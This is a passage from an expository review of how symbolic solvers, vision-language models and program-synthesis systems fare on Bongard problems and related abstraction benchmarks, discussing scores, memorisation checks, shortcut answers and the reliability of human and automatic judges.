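The abstract puzzles are a better test of reasoning because their images share an attribute instead of a particular program. On these puzzles, the models averaged 61.0% even when given the exact commands for every drawing. The 2020 prototype network scored about the same from pictures, and even the less careful group of people averaged 71.0%.

Telling the models the rule didn't help either. Their average on the abstract puzzles rose by 0.1 points, so finding the rule can't have been the only difficulty. (The paper's printed prompt for the condition without the rule also contains a line that supplies it. If this is more than a printing mistake, the two conditions were nearly the same. Either way, the models scored about 61% with the rule in front of them.)

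The format of the programs probably explains some of this. An outline of straight lines is convex if it goes round once and always turns the same way, so a solver can check convexity by reading the turns in the program. To find a neck, the solver has to calculate where each corner lies and compare the width of the shape in several places. A person can see the neck in the drawing without calculating anything, so for a rule like this the program may be harder to use than the picture.

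## Do explicit rules and programs do better?

The action programs in Bongard-LOGO describe drawings. A program can also express the rule itself, as code that takes an image and returns true or false. A computer can run this code on all twelve images to check whether the rule separates the two sides, whereas a rule in words needs a person or a model to interpret it. Finding the right program is the difficult part. Early researchers wrote its building blocks by hand, and more recent researchers use neural networks to supply them.

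### Solvers without neural networks

Maksimov supplied the vocabulary and search order for the 1975 program by hand. Langenfeld and colleagues list the program among the early solvers but give no score for it, so it is hard to compare with the others.

RF4, which Saito and Nakano published in 1996, uses inductive logic programming, a method that searches for a logical rule true of the positive examples and false of the negative ones. According to Depeweg and colleagues, it solved 41 of Bongard's hundred puzzles. But its designers translated every image into logical formulas by hand, so RF4 never had to process a drawing. They presumably also left out most of the facts about each image that were irrelevant to the rule, which would have made the search much easier.

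Phaeaco, Foundalis's 2006 program, starts from the pixels and produces an English phrase describing one or both sides of a problem (*Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Foundalis wrote the procedures that find and describe shapes, but not the descriptions.

Some sources credit Phaeaco with solving about 10 puzzles and others with 15, mostly because it solved some of them only some of the time. Foundalis ran the program 50 times on each of 15 puzzles. It solved BP#2, BP#3 and BP#15 every time, but BP#22, which is about whether the shapes in an image have similar sizes, only three times. At these success rates, Phaeaco would solve about nine puzzles on average in a single run through all 15. It solved BP#8 (shapes on the right against shapes on the left) in 14 of 50 runs. None of the eight VLMs that Wüst and colleagues tested two decades later ever solved that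 puzzle.

Depeweg and colleagues also started from images, but first made clean, high-resolution copies of the drawings, because they weren't studying image processing.

| Solver | What people supplied | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| RF4 | A logical description of every image | 41 |
| Phaeaco | Procedures for finding and describing shapes | About 9 in an average run, 15 at least once |
| Depeweg and colleagues | Clean images, shape detectors and a grammar for rules | 35 |

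### How a grammar of rules solves BP#6

The solver by Depeweg and colleagues first finds the separate objects in each image. It identifies circles, triangles and rectangles and measures properties such as position, size and number of corners. It then searches for a rule built from these shapes and properties with a fixed grammar.

Each rule starts with the side it describes, so there are two options. Next comes a test, such as "there is at least one", with eight options. The test applies to a set of shapes, which has 17 options, including "triangles" and "the solid ones among". For BP#6, which contrasts triangles with quadrilaterals, the best rule for the left side is

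LEFT: ∃(TRIANGLES)

which means that every left-hand image contains a triangle and no right-hand image does.

Before considering the images, the solver gives each rule a probability, called the prior. The prior is a product with one factor for each kind of part. If a kind of part has *k* options and the rule uses it *n* times, choosing the options *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₖ times, its factor is

(*k* − 1)! × *c*₁! × *c*₂! × … × *c*ₖ! / (*n* + *k* − 1)!

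When a rule uses a kind of part only once, this is 1/*k*. The rule about triangles therefore has a prior of 1/2 × 1/8 × 1/17, or 1/272. "There is exactly one triangle on the left" also requires a choice among four numbers, so its prior is a quarter of that.

The images then rule out most of the candidate rules. A rule has a likelihood of 1 if it separates the sides and meets a few other conditions, and 0 if it doesn't. "There is a shape on the left" has the same prior as the rule about triangles, but it is true of all twelve images, so its likelihood is 0. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives a number proportional to the rule's final probability.

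The table compares the priors with the results for BP#6. The last column shows how often each rule came up in the solver's search.

| Rule | Prior | Share of results |
|---|---|---|
| There is a triangle on the left | 1/272 | 69% |
| There is exactly one triangle on the left | 1/1,088 | 17% |
| The shapes on the right have more corners | 1/2,720 | 7% |
| Filling in the triangles on the left gives at least one shape | 1/9,792 | 2% |

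In every row, the share is about 188 times the prior. The method should give the same ratio for all four rules, because they fit the images equally well and differ only in simplicity.

The other conditions on the likelihood reflect the idea that Bongard chose his images to communicate a rule. For example, "there is a triangle or a circle on the left" also separates the two sides of BP#6. But the puzzle contains no circles, and a designer who had this rule in mind would have drawn at least one. The solver therefore gives the rule a likelihood of 0. Similarly, a rule about one shape being inside another is possible only if an image in the puzzle shows this. Depeweg and colleagues report that they couldn't get the system to work without this kind of reasoning, because there were too many rules to search.

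Even with it, the solver can't list every rule. It starts with one rule, repeatedly replaces a random part of it, and tends to keep changes that make the rule more probable. It can temporarily accept rules that misclassify a few images, but it discards those rules at the end. In BP#6, it discarded only 382 of about 300,000 results.

The prior also gives higher probability to rules that repeat a part, which helps with the doubly nested shapes in BP#71. The grammar can express the intended rule as ∃(INSIDE(INSIDE(FIGURES))), and repeating INSIDE makes it twice as probable as a rule of the same length whose three set options are all different.

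### The limits of a fixed grammar

Depeweg and colleagues tried their solver on only 39 of the hundred puzzles. They left out those with overlapping shapes, those that require outside knowledge, such as the letters in BP#100, and those whose solutions the grammar couldn't express. All three researchers judged the solver's highest-ranked rules reasonable for 35 of the 39. A fair comparison with RF4 would therefore use a score of 35 out of 100, although RF4 had the easier input.

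In the four remaining puzzles, the solver ranked the intended rule in its top five but put a shorter rule first. In BP#66, for instance, some circles are joined and others are separate, and the intended rule is whether the separate ones form a horizontal or a vertical line. The solver treated each group of joined circles as one object and correctly found that the heights of all the objects were more alike on the left.

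The grammar also affects what counts as a solution. It has no word for "quadrilateral", so the solver's best description of the right side of BP#6 was "more corners". Depeweg and colleagues tried to avoid adding a word for every difficult puzzle, which would raise the score without making the method more general. The 2024 journal version, *Solving Bongard Problems with a Visual Language and Pragmatic Constraints*, still describes progress on the puzzles as very limited.

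*Using Program Synthesis and Inductive Logic Programming to solve Bongard Problems* (2021) tried to produce the descriptions automatically. It used DreamCoder, a system that learns to write programs, to find code that redraws each image, and then looked for a logical rule in that code. The system could solve Bongard problems that the researchers had generated by computer, but this doesn't show how well it would handle Bongard's hand-drawn ones.

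### Having a model write the programs

A large language model can write code for a concept that nobody has put into a grammar. Langenfeld and colleagues use a VLM both to suggest rules and to write programs that test them. Their system works as follows:

1. The VLM receives all twelve images and suggests six rules, with the solutions to the three preceding puzzles as examples. It then suggests six more, with the solutions to three randomly chosen puzzles as examples.
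2. For each rule, the VLM writes five programs, using ten labelled images and keeping one image from each side for a later test. Each program first has to find the relevant objects and then decide which side the image belongs on.
3. If a program needs a number that is hard to guess, such as a cut-off, the VLM gives a range. A search algorithm then spends 15 steps looking for the value that sorts the most images correctly.
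4. If the program still makes mistakes, the VLM can revise it once, and the search runs again.
5. The system keeps the best programs, provided they sort at least nine of the ten images correctly, and they vote on the two images kept back. If no program is good enough, the VLM sorts those two images itself by reasoning in words.
6. The system chooses the rule with the best results.

BP#11, which contrasts elongated shapes with compact ones, shows why the search for numbers is useful. A program can measure how close a shape is to a circle with the formula

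4π × area / perimeter²

This gives 1 for a circle, 0.79 for a square, 0.50 for a rectangle four times as long as it is wide, and 0.31 for one eight times as long. But the VLM can't easily tell from the drawings where to set the cut-off for "elongated". Suppose the five elongated shapes measure between 0.25 and 0.50, and the five compact ones between 0.65 and 0.95. A cut-off of 0.40 would misclassify some elongated shapes, but any value between 0.50 and 0.65 would sort all ten correctly.

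The algorithm, called Bayesian optimisation, chooses the next value to try based on the scores of earlier ones. The two held-out images then show whether the chosen cut-off works for shapes that didn't influence it.

The formula doesn't measure exactly what "elongated" means. A compact shape with a very jagged edge also gets a low value, because its perimeter is long. BP#12 is about the outline a rubber band would form around each shape, so a program should measure that outline instead.

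On its own, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered BP#11 with a rule about rotational symmetry, which only one of the two human raters accepted. With the full system, it correctly answered that the shapes were longer in one dimension than in the other.

### Did the programs cause the improvement?

With the full system, Claude's score rose from 44 to 51 of the 99 puzzles. The researchers' lists of answers show that it solved 13 puzzles it had failed before, but failed six it had solved. If the system made no real difference and each of these 19 changes were a coin toss, at least 13 would be gains about 8% of the time.

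GPT-4o improved too, gaining 13 puzzles and losing seven. (The paper reports a rise from 24 to 31, but its list for GPT-4o alone contains 25 correct answers to these puzzles.) Luck is a less likely explanation because both models made similar gains, although many of the changes were close calls. In nine of Claude's 19 changes, one of the two raters accepted the answer that wasn't counted as correct.

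It's harder to tell whether the programs were responsible. The full system could choose among twelve suggested rules, while the models working alone gave only one. The full system also received solutions to other puzzles as examples. Langenfeld and colleagues didn't test a version that chose among the same twelve rules by reasoning only in words, so extra guesses or better examples might explain some of the gain.

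The researchers also gave the system a library of programs for 59 of Bongard's puzzles, which they had written by hand or edited from the output of earlier versions. When the VLM writes code for a rule, it receives the library program with the most similar rule. The paper doesn't mention excluding the program for the puzzle being solved. If the system can retrieve that program, the VLM may only need to adapt code that already works.

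This wouldn't reveal the answer directly, because the VLM has to suggest a rule before it receives a program. For example, the library includes BP#40, which depends on whether three dots lie on a line. Its program checks whether any dot is close enough to the line through two others. The full system still failed the puzzle with both models. Claude's chosen rule was that the image didn't contain exactly four black circles.

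Another weakness is that the system ranks rules by how well they sort the images and, as far as the paper describes, gives no extra weight to simpler ones. On BP#6, Claude alone gave the simple answer, triangles against quadrilaterals. The full system chose a more complicated rule about triangles or triangular parts with a corner pointing up or down, and one rater rejected it. Depeweg and colleagues use their prior to prevent this kind of mistake.

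A program can also succeed when the rule it is supposed to represent is wrong, because the VLM writes the code with the labelled images available and the search then adjusts the code to fit the labels. A good score therefore doesn't show that the program matches the rule. BP#75 may be an example. In its left-hand images the triangle is inside the bend of the arc, but the system answered that the arc opens away from the triangle, which is the wrong way round.

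Langenfeld and colleagues believe that 51 is the first score by a computer above the human average of 47, which comes from online participants. A 2023 system by Grinberg and colleagues reportedly solves nearly all the puzzles, but this is unconfirmed, and Langenfeld and colleagues don't mention the system in their history of solvers. Such a score would mean little without knowing the system's input, because a solver that receives descriptions of the images, as RF4 does, skips much of the task.

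### Building rules from a model's vocabulary

*Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* combines a fixed grammar with a vocabulary that changes from puzzle to puzzle. A VLM receives the labelled images and lists objects, properties and actions that may be relevant, such as "candles", "colourful" and "blow". It then records which occur in each image. An ordinary search program combines these words into rules with operations such as "and", "not" and counting.

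The search starts with the words that have the highest weights. A word's weight is the share of positive images that contain it, multiplied by the share of its appearances that are in positive images. A word that occurs in all six positive images and one negative image has a weight of 6/6 × 6/7, or 0.86. A word that occurs in one positive image and one negative image has a weight of 1/6 × 1/2, or 0.08. After ten seconds, the program returns the rule that correctly sorts the largest number of labelled images, using the weights to break ties.

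In one of the paper's examples, a VLM working alone suggests that all the positive images contain candles, but a negative image also contains them. The search finds "birthday cake and candles", which fits all the labels.

The researchers tested five open VLMs on images that hadn't been used to find the rule. The table shows the models' average accuracy, and guessing would score 50%.

| Test set | VLM alone | With programs |
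|---|---|---|
| Bongard-HOI | 64.3% | 72.9% |
| Bongard-OpenWorld | 63.0% | 64.2% |
| Bongard-RWR | 50.1% | 53.3% |
| COCOLogic (photographs with logical rules) | 75.0% | 77.5% |
| CLEVR-Hans3 (computer-rendered objects) | 48.5% | 75.2% |

All five averages rose, but nearly two-thirds of the total gain came from CLEVR-Hans3, which has only three rules. The method helped little on Bongard-RWR, the photographic set that keeps Bongard's own rules. This is probably partly because the method records which things are in an image but doesn't track each object separately, so it can't easily express where one object is relative to another. Many of Bongard's puzzles depend on such spatial relations.

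The search seems to have contributed more than the descriptions. When language models were given the same lists of objects and properties and had to find the rule themselves, they did worse than the search.

On CLEVR-Hans3, GPT-5 also produced about a twelfth as much text when it used programs instead of extended reasoning. It scored 68.3% with programs and 65.0% with extended reasoning, but each score comes from a single run, so the reduction in text is better established than the small improvement in accuracy.

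People can also inspect and correct the rules. The researchers noticed that an InternVL3 model often left out object sizes on CLEVR-Hans3, where size mattered. They added functions that queried size directly, and accuracy rose to 96%. The system was easy to repair, but the repair depended on people knowing what was missing.

### Training a model to write programs

Xu and colleagues trained small VLMs both to find rules in puzzles and to turn rules into programs. Their collection, Bongard-Forge100k, has 108,797 generated puzzles: 86,000 for training, 19,297 for testing on familiar rules, and 3,500 for testing on new combinations of rules. Each rule comes with code that checks whether a scene obeys it. When a rule has two conditions, some of the right-hand images meet one condition but not the other, so neither condition alone is enough to solve the puzzle.

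The training method, RuleForge, has three stages. In the first, the model learns to choose and state rules, check suggested rules and report facts about the images. In the second, it also learns from example programs, each drawing six scenes that obey a given rule and six that break it. In the third, the model writes six programs for each rule, and training favours those whose scenes pass the check. The model also keeps practising the first-stage tasks.

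These programs draw new images, whereas those of Langenfeld and colleagues test a rule on the images in the puzzle. Drawing new images is similar to the test of understanding that Kharagorgiev proposed in 2018. The table shows the percentage of correct scenes when the model received the rule in words. A program that failed to run scored zero.

| Model | Familiar rules, stage two → stage three | New combinations, stage two → stage three |
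|---|---|---|
| UniLIP | 60.4 → 71.0 | 23.3 → 38.4 |
| InternVL3.5 | 59.6 → 67.5 | 18.8 → 25.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 54.6 → 61.2 | 25.0 → 34.5 |
| Show-o2 | 67.8 → 71.4 | 10.4 → 23.0 |
| GPT-6-Sol, without this training | 85.4 | 83.4 |

Before training, none of the four small models exceeded 3% on familiar rules. GPT-6-Sol did best without any training on the task, although it received full instructions for the drawing commands, while the trained models got only short prompts.

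The gains in the third stage came mostly from programs that no longer crashed. For new combinations, the share of UniLIP's programs that ran rose from 33% to 54%, but with only 24 combinations, that is five more working programs. Among the programs that ran, about 70% of the scenes were correct both before and after this stage. The other three models also show no clear improvement in the share of correct scenes among programs that ran, though the programs that started working may have been for harder rules.

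In another of the researchers' experiments, a trained model first had to state the rule of a puzzle and then write a program from its own statement. On new combinations, 42.6% of the programs ran and 21.2% of all the scenes were correct, so the programs that ran got about half of their scenes right. A program that runs but ignores the rule would do as well on average, because half of its scenes are supposed to obey the rule and half are supposed to break it. When the model was given the correct rule, the programs that ran got about 63% of their scenes right.

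Learning to write programs may have helped one model, UniLIP, state rules. It stated 2.7% of the new combinations correctly after the first stage and 16.5% after the third. When the researchers replaced the second stage with more practice on the puzzles, without programs, it reached only 8.2%. But the other three models finished below 2%, and the researchers trained each model only once.

### Which puzzles suit code?

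Langenfeld and colleagues also tested their programs on verification, which measures the quality of the programs separately from the difficulty of proposing a rule. The table shows Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on single images, with the puzzles divided into the same five groups Wüst and colleagues used.

| Group | Words only | Programs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 90.4% | 85.8% | **91.9%** |
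| Size | **97.2%** | 93.1% | 95.8% |
| Number | **87.8%** | 75.6% | 83.3% |
| Same | 84.5% | **89.3%** | **89.3%** |
| Spatial | 74.4% | 79.2% | **81.5%** |

Programs helped most with spatial puzzles, which are the largest group and the one where VLMs have been weakest. Once a program has found a triangle and a circle, it can compare their positions exactly. Concepts such as "triangular", which can apply to a shape with zigzag edges, are easier to judge in words.

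Programs did badly at counting because it is hard for them to identify what to count, though the counting itself is easy for a computer. In many of Bongard's number puzzles, the parts to be counted differ from image to image, so code that finds them in one drawing may not find them in another. The combined system also did worse than words alone on these puzzles. It uses a program whenever one sorts nine of the ten labelled images correctly, even if the VLM would have judged the remaining images better.

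Programs are useful only if the model writes them well. GPT-4o did worse with programs alone than with words alone in all five groups. Its overall accuracy was 77.5% with words alone, 72.7% with programs alone, and only 79.0% with both.

A good test also can't help if the right rule is never suggested, and the older approach still has an advantage here. The hand-written grammar of Depeweg and colleagues solved 14 puzzles that Claude's full system failed. Claude's system solved 31 that the grammar didn't, and both solved another 21, so together they solved 66 of the hundred. The comparison favours the grammar somewhat, because its designers knew the puzzles when they chose its vocabulary and judged the answers themselves.

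BP#71 is one of the 14. Claude's system chose a rule about a shape with something inside it, but the correct rule has one more level of nesting, which the grammar can express with just one more use of INSIDE.

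## What does a right answer show about abstraction?

A solver can give the right answer to a Bongard problem without having the concept. It may have remembered the solution, found some other difference between the sides, eliminated the wrong options or benefited from a generous judge. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) describes a similar problem with tests of logic. If a test scores only final answers, models get credit for right answers reached through bad reasoning.

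Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore ask models for proofs that a program can check. They found that models often write proofs with faulty steps that the same models reject when shown those steps alone. Similarly, OpenAI's o1 stated the rule for at least 26 of Bongard's puzzles but couldn't sort their images correctly.

### Could the models have remembered the solutions?

The hundred puzzles and their solutions have been online for many years, for example in Foundalis's *Index of Bongard Problems* and the page of solutions it links to. Some pages print a puzzle and its solution together, as Hodges does with BP#10, and a VLM could learn from these to connect the drawings with the rule.

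Wüst and colleagues used high-resolution copies of the drawings, which are less common online, but acknowledge that the puzzles may still be in the training data. The sharper copies probably offer little protection, because they show the same shapes in the same places.

Langenfeld and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation by swapping the two sides in their verification task. Normally, the left-hand images are the positive examples, so for BP#6 the model has to accept triangles and reject quadrilaterals. In the swapped version, it has to do the opposite. A model that had memorised which drawings count as positive would do much worse after the swap.

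Neither model's accuracy changed much after the swap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's went from 0.835 to 0.838 and GPT-4o's from 0.775 to 0.771, differences of only four or five images out of 1,200 (twelve in each of a hundred puzzles). Langenfeld and colleagues conclude that memorisation doesn't fully explain how well the models do.

However, the models received the rule in both versions, so the check can't show whether they recall rules when they have to solve a puzzle from scratch. Swapping the sides in open-ended solving wouldn't show this either, because a model that remembers "triangles against quadrilaterals" can reverse it. A better check would keep the drawings and change the rule. The shapes in BP#6 are either outlines or solid black, so someone could sort the same images by whether the shapes are filled. A model that relied on memory would still answer with triangles and quadrilaterals.

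Existing results give mixed hints about whether models answer from memory. Memory doesn't supply every answer, because none of the eight models tested by Wüst and colleagues ever found the rule for BP#8, even though the published solutions include it. On the other hand, Claude's successes are concentrated in the early puzzles. With the full system built by Langenfeld and colleagues, it solved 34 of the first fifty and 18 of the last fifty, while the average online participant solved about 25 of the first fifty (excluding BP#1) and 22 of the last fifty.

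Memorisation could produce this pattern if books and websites reproduce the early puzzles more often than the later ones. The models' weakness with spatial rules could also produce it, since at least 24 of the 41 spatial puzzles are in the second half.

### Shortcuts and elimination

A rule can fit all twelve images without being the concept the designer had in mind. For BP#86, Claude's system answered that every right-hand image contains a point where four or more lines meet. Both human raters accepted this answer, although Wüst and colleagues class BP#86 as a puzzle about number. The rule would fail on a new drawing that had the right number of parts but no such point.

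BP#31 is a less clear case. It contrasts one line with two, but the system's answer distinguished a curve that crosses itself from separate curves. This rule would sort new drawings just as well as counting the lines. To apply it, a solver must tell one curve from another, so it already needs most of the concept of one line versus two, even if its answer doesn't mention number.

Shortcuts can also reflect good understanding. Arkoudas and Batzoglou give the example of deciding whether two colours are enough to colour a network of points so that linked points always differ. Someone who knows the relevant theorem can answer "no" after spotting a single loop with an odd number of points. The theorem guarantees that this works for every network, but the meeting point in BP#86 may not appear in the next drawing.

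In multiple-choice tests, a solver can score well with very rough knowledge. Suppose a model can tell only which of five groups a puzzle belongs to (concept, size, number, same or spatial), and picks at random among the options from that group. If all hundred rule pairs were listed, it would get one puzzle right per group on average, or 5 in total. If the list held only the correct pair and nine others chosen at random, it would get about 38 right, because far fewer options would come from the right group.

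LLaVA-OneVision, the weakest model in the study, scored 6 with the full list and 37 with the short one. These scores don't prove that it worked this way, but scoring 37 requires no more knowledge than this. Scoring 91 with ten options, as o1 did, requires more.

### How reliable are the judges?

Langenfeld and colleagues publish both raters' verdicts on every answer. For the hundred answers from Claude's full system, the two raters disagreed ten times. The first accepted 56 answers and the second accepted 58. They both accepted 52, and at least one of them accepted 62, so the same answers could score anything from 52 to 62 depending on how the researchers combined the verdicts. (These totals include BP#1, which the published score of 51 leaves out.)

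Some of the raters' disagreements are about vague wording. For BP#84, the system answered that a square is outside or at the edge of an arrangement of circles and not in the centre, which satisfied only one rater. Other disagreements seem to come from leniency. One rater accepted the answer to BP#75 even though it had the arc facing the wrong way.

GPT-4o, the judge used by Wüst and colleagues, agreed with human experts on 91% of answers. Two human raters agreed with each other on 90% of a different set of answers, so an automatic judge may be about as reliable as a second person. The comparison is rough because agreement is easier when most answers in a set are clearly right or clearly wrong. The two raters accepted 56% and 58% of the answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at those rates, they would still have agreed about half the time.

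### A new puzzle about Fibonacci numbers

The simplest way to rule out memorised solutions is to draw a new puzzle. In *BP1293 Line segment separates the dots into two consecutive Fibonacci numbers*, Hodges presents one made by hand in August 2026 to test models that couldn't have seen it during training. Every image contains a line segment and some dots. In the left-hand images, the numbers of dots on the two sides of the line are neighbours in the Fibonacci sequence, where each number is the sum of the previous two (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on).

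The two groups in the six left-hand images have 0 and 1, 1 and 1, 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 5, and 5 and 8 dots. Several right-hand images are near misses that exclude simpler rules. One has 2 and 5 dots, so it isn't enough for both groups to be Fibonacci numbers. Another has 0 and 3, so it isn't enough for the total to be a Fibonacci number.

The Encyclopedia's page for the puzzle doesn't name the models or give their answers, and a single puzzle can show very little anyway. A correct answer would show that a model can find a rule without having memorised the solution, but not that it can form a new concept, because the Fibonacci sequence is one of the best-known patterns in mathematics. A wrong answer might only mean that the model had miscounted the dots, since one image contains thirteen.

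A single right answer could also be luck, since a model that solves only one in twenty puzzles like this has a 5% chance of solving the first one it tries. Ten correct answers to ten new puzzles would establish, with 95% confidence, only that the model's success rate was above 74%. The Fibonacci puzzle also can't stay new for long, because its solution is now online and later models may train on it.

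### Abstraction as transfer

Whether solving many new puzzles would show that a model can abstract depends partly on what abstraction means. One view is that a solver has a concept only if it can use it in cases unlike those it learned from. Researchers often associate this view with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, and François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles.

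Melanie Mitchell has worked on AI and human cognition for four decades (Riley, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, 2026). In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she discusses why AI doesn't reason as people do and how researchers could measure machine cognition better. *Unicode Analogies* (Spratley, 2023) ties understanding a concept to perceiving it in very different images and being able to use it.

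The best argument for this view is that developers can raise the score on almost any fixed test by supplying enough practice or built-in knowledge. Chollet therefore considers both how well a system performs and how efficiently it learns something new. The results of networks trained on Bongard-LOGO support the argument, since these networks did much worse on the classic puzzles than on new ones from the generator that produced their training puzzles.

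Several of Bongard's hundred puzzles contrast triangles with quadrilaterals in very different drawings, so together they provide a small test of transfer. The shapes are plain in BP#6, some have zigzag edges in BP#10, sets of lines only suggest them in BP#96, and hatching obscures them in BP#98. Both raters accepted the answers about triangles that Claude's full system gave for BP#10, BP#96 and BP#98, and one accepted its answer for BP#6.

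The system's prompts included the solutions to the three preceding puzzles, so this apparent transfer may have come from the prompt. The prompt for BP#98 included the solution to BP#96, which already contained the concept. BP#10 and BP#96 are better evidence of transfer because the puzzles just before them aren't about triangles.

Combining concepts is another kind of transfer. Langenfeld and colleagues report that VLMs did about as well as people, or better, on earlier puzzles about dents and triangles, but that their own system failed BP#75, which combines a triangle with the hollow side of an arc. They take this as a sign that VLMs have trouble combining concepts they can recognise separately. But the system's answer combined the two concepts and got only the direction wrong, so the mistake could just as easily have come from misreading the drawings.

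Scores on ARC-AGI have risen very quickly without settling whether a system's abilities transfer. In the first two versions, the solver works out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* contrasts these "passive" tests with the third version, which consists of games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Leading models scored below 1% in early tests of this version. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for the arcade game Breakout, and that models could beat a level without learning the game. Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026), in *DiG-bench*, report that Prime Agent, a system running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, has since scored 95.5% on the public games, which developers can study in advance. On the 20 hardest games in their own collection,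 where players also have to discover the rules, Prime Agent did no better than Opus 5 running with only basic software.

### Pattern matching and reasoning

Hodges thinks the line between pattern matching and reasoning is blurry. People often imply that it is clear when they dismiss AI systems as mere pattern matchers. To support the blurry view, Hodges cites Hofstadter, who wrote that Bongard problems were for "pattern-recognizers, whether human or machine", but also placed the skill of solving them "very close to the core of 'pure' intelligence".

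If everything Hofstadter's solver has to do counts as pattern recognition, including revising its own descriptions, then we learn very little about a machine's limits by calling it a pattern matcher. Hodges suggests asking instead how abstract the machine's patterns can become, and whether it can recognise them in situations unlike earlier ones.

Mitchell and Chollet also ask that last question, so the two views disagree less about how to test a machine than about what to call its abilities. Even if nobody can say exactly where reasoning begins, a model that recites a published solution is clearly doing something different from one that works out the rule for a new drawing.

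Some programs openly combine search with pattern matching. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, which has no neural network. It searches for short programs that explain the examples in a puzzle, and uses simple pattern matchers to guide the search. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. The score is low, but it shows that explicit search guided by pattern matching can solve some puzzles of this kind.

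The blog post *On Bongard problems and the shape of thought* (2025) suggests that if a Bongard problem is a piece of communication, a right answer may mainly show that the solver agrees with the designer. A wrong answer may then mean only that the solver expected a different sort of rule. This fits answers that separate the images in an unintended way, but not answers that misdescribe the drawings, such as the one for BP#75.

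### How much of the difficulty is eyesight?

Visual puzzles may mostly measure how well a model sees. Battleday and colleagues argue that ARC-AGI-3 mixes discovery with visual perception, and that the ideas behind its games are fairly simple. To check, they translated five of the games into text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all five in about as many steps as people needed.

This is good evidence that perception was a large part of the difficulty, and it agrees with experiments in which weak VLMs did much better when given GPT-4o's descriptions of photographs. But anyone or any model that describes an image has to choose what to include, and that choice may identify the important objects for the model solving the problem. Chalmers and colleagues made the same criticism of hand-written descriptions in 1992.

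The rest of the study shows that accurate perception isn't enough. All 70 of the researchers' own games consist of short strings of text, so they require almost no visual perception. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of them when it had to discover the rules, and 69 when the researchers told it the rules. Finding the rule was clearly the main obstacle in these games.

Machine vision has also improved. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, models draw an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon matched the human score of 0.586, on a scale where random answers get 0 and perfect ones get 1. Working out how rooms connect is very different from judging whether a triangle is inside the bend of an arc. Still, if poor spatial perception was the main reason the VLMs of 2024 and 2025 failed Bongard's spatial puzzles, current models should do much better on them. If they still can't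 find the rules, poor perception becomes a less convincing explanation.

### Do people face the same standard?

Researchers tend to explain human failures differently from model failures. Wüst and colleagues attribute their online participants' low scores to varied backgrounds and a wish to save time, but the models' failures partly to "a lack of understanding of these elementary visual concepts".

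They have some grounds for this, because the models also made mistakes when they received the rule and only had to sort the images. But the human participants never did that task. None of the twenty solved BP#4, which contrasts convex and nonconvex shapes, even though people can see dents. To find out why the participants failed, researchers would have to give people the rule and ask them to sort the drawings.

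It is reasonable to interpret people's and models' failures somewhat differently. Plenty of everyday evidence shows that people can see dents, and a person who can state a rule can usually apply it. Models often fail to apply rules they can state, so it is riskier to assume that a model's mistake was a lapse of attention. That doesn't justify testing people and models under different conditions, such as strictly limiting the length of a model's answer while giving people unlimited time.

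Comparisons can also favour people by combining their best results. In the text games by Battleday and colleagues, the human standard is 70 out of 70 because at least one person won each game on a first attempt. The researchers recruited players partly from puzzle-solving communities and only wanted to confirm that people could win the games. Opus 5 won 50 games, mostly with one attempt at each. Taking the best model's result on each game raises the total to 57, which is the fairer figure to compare with 70. Neither 57 nor 70 shows how many games a typical person would win.
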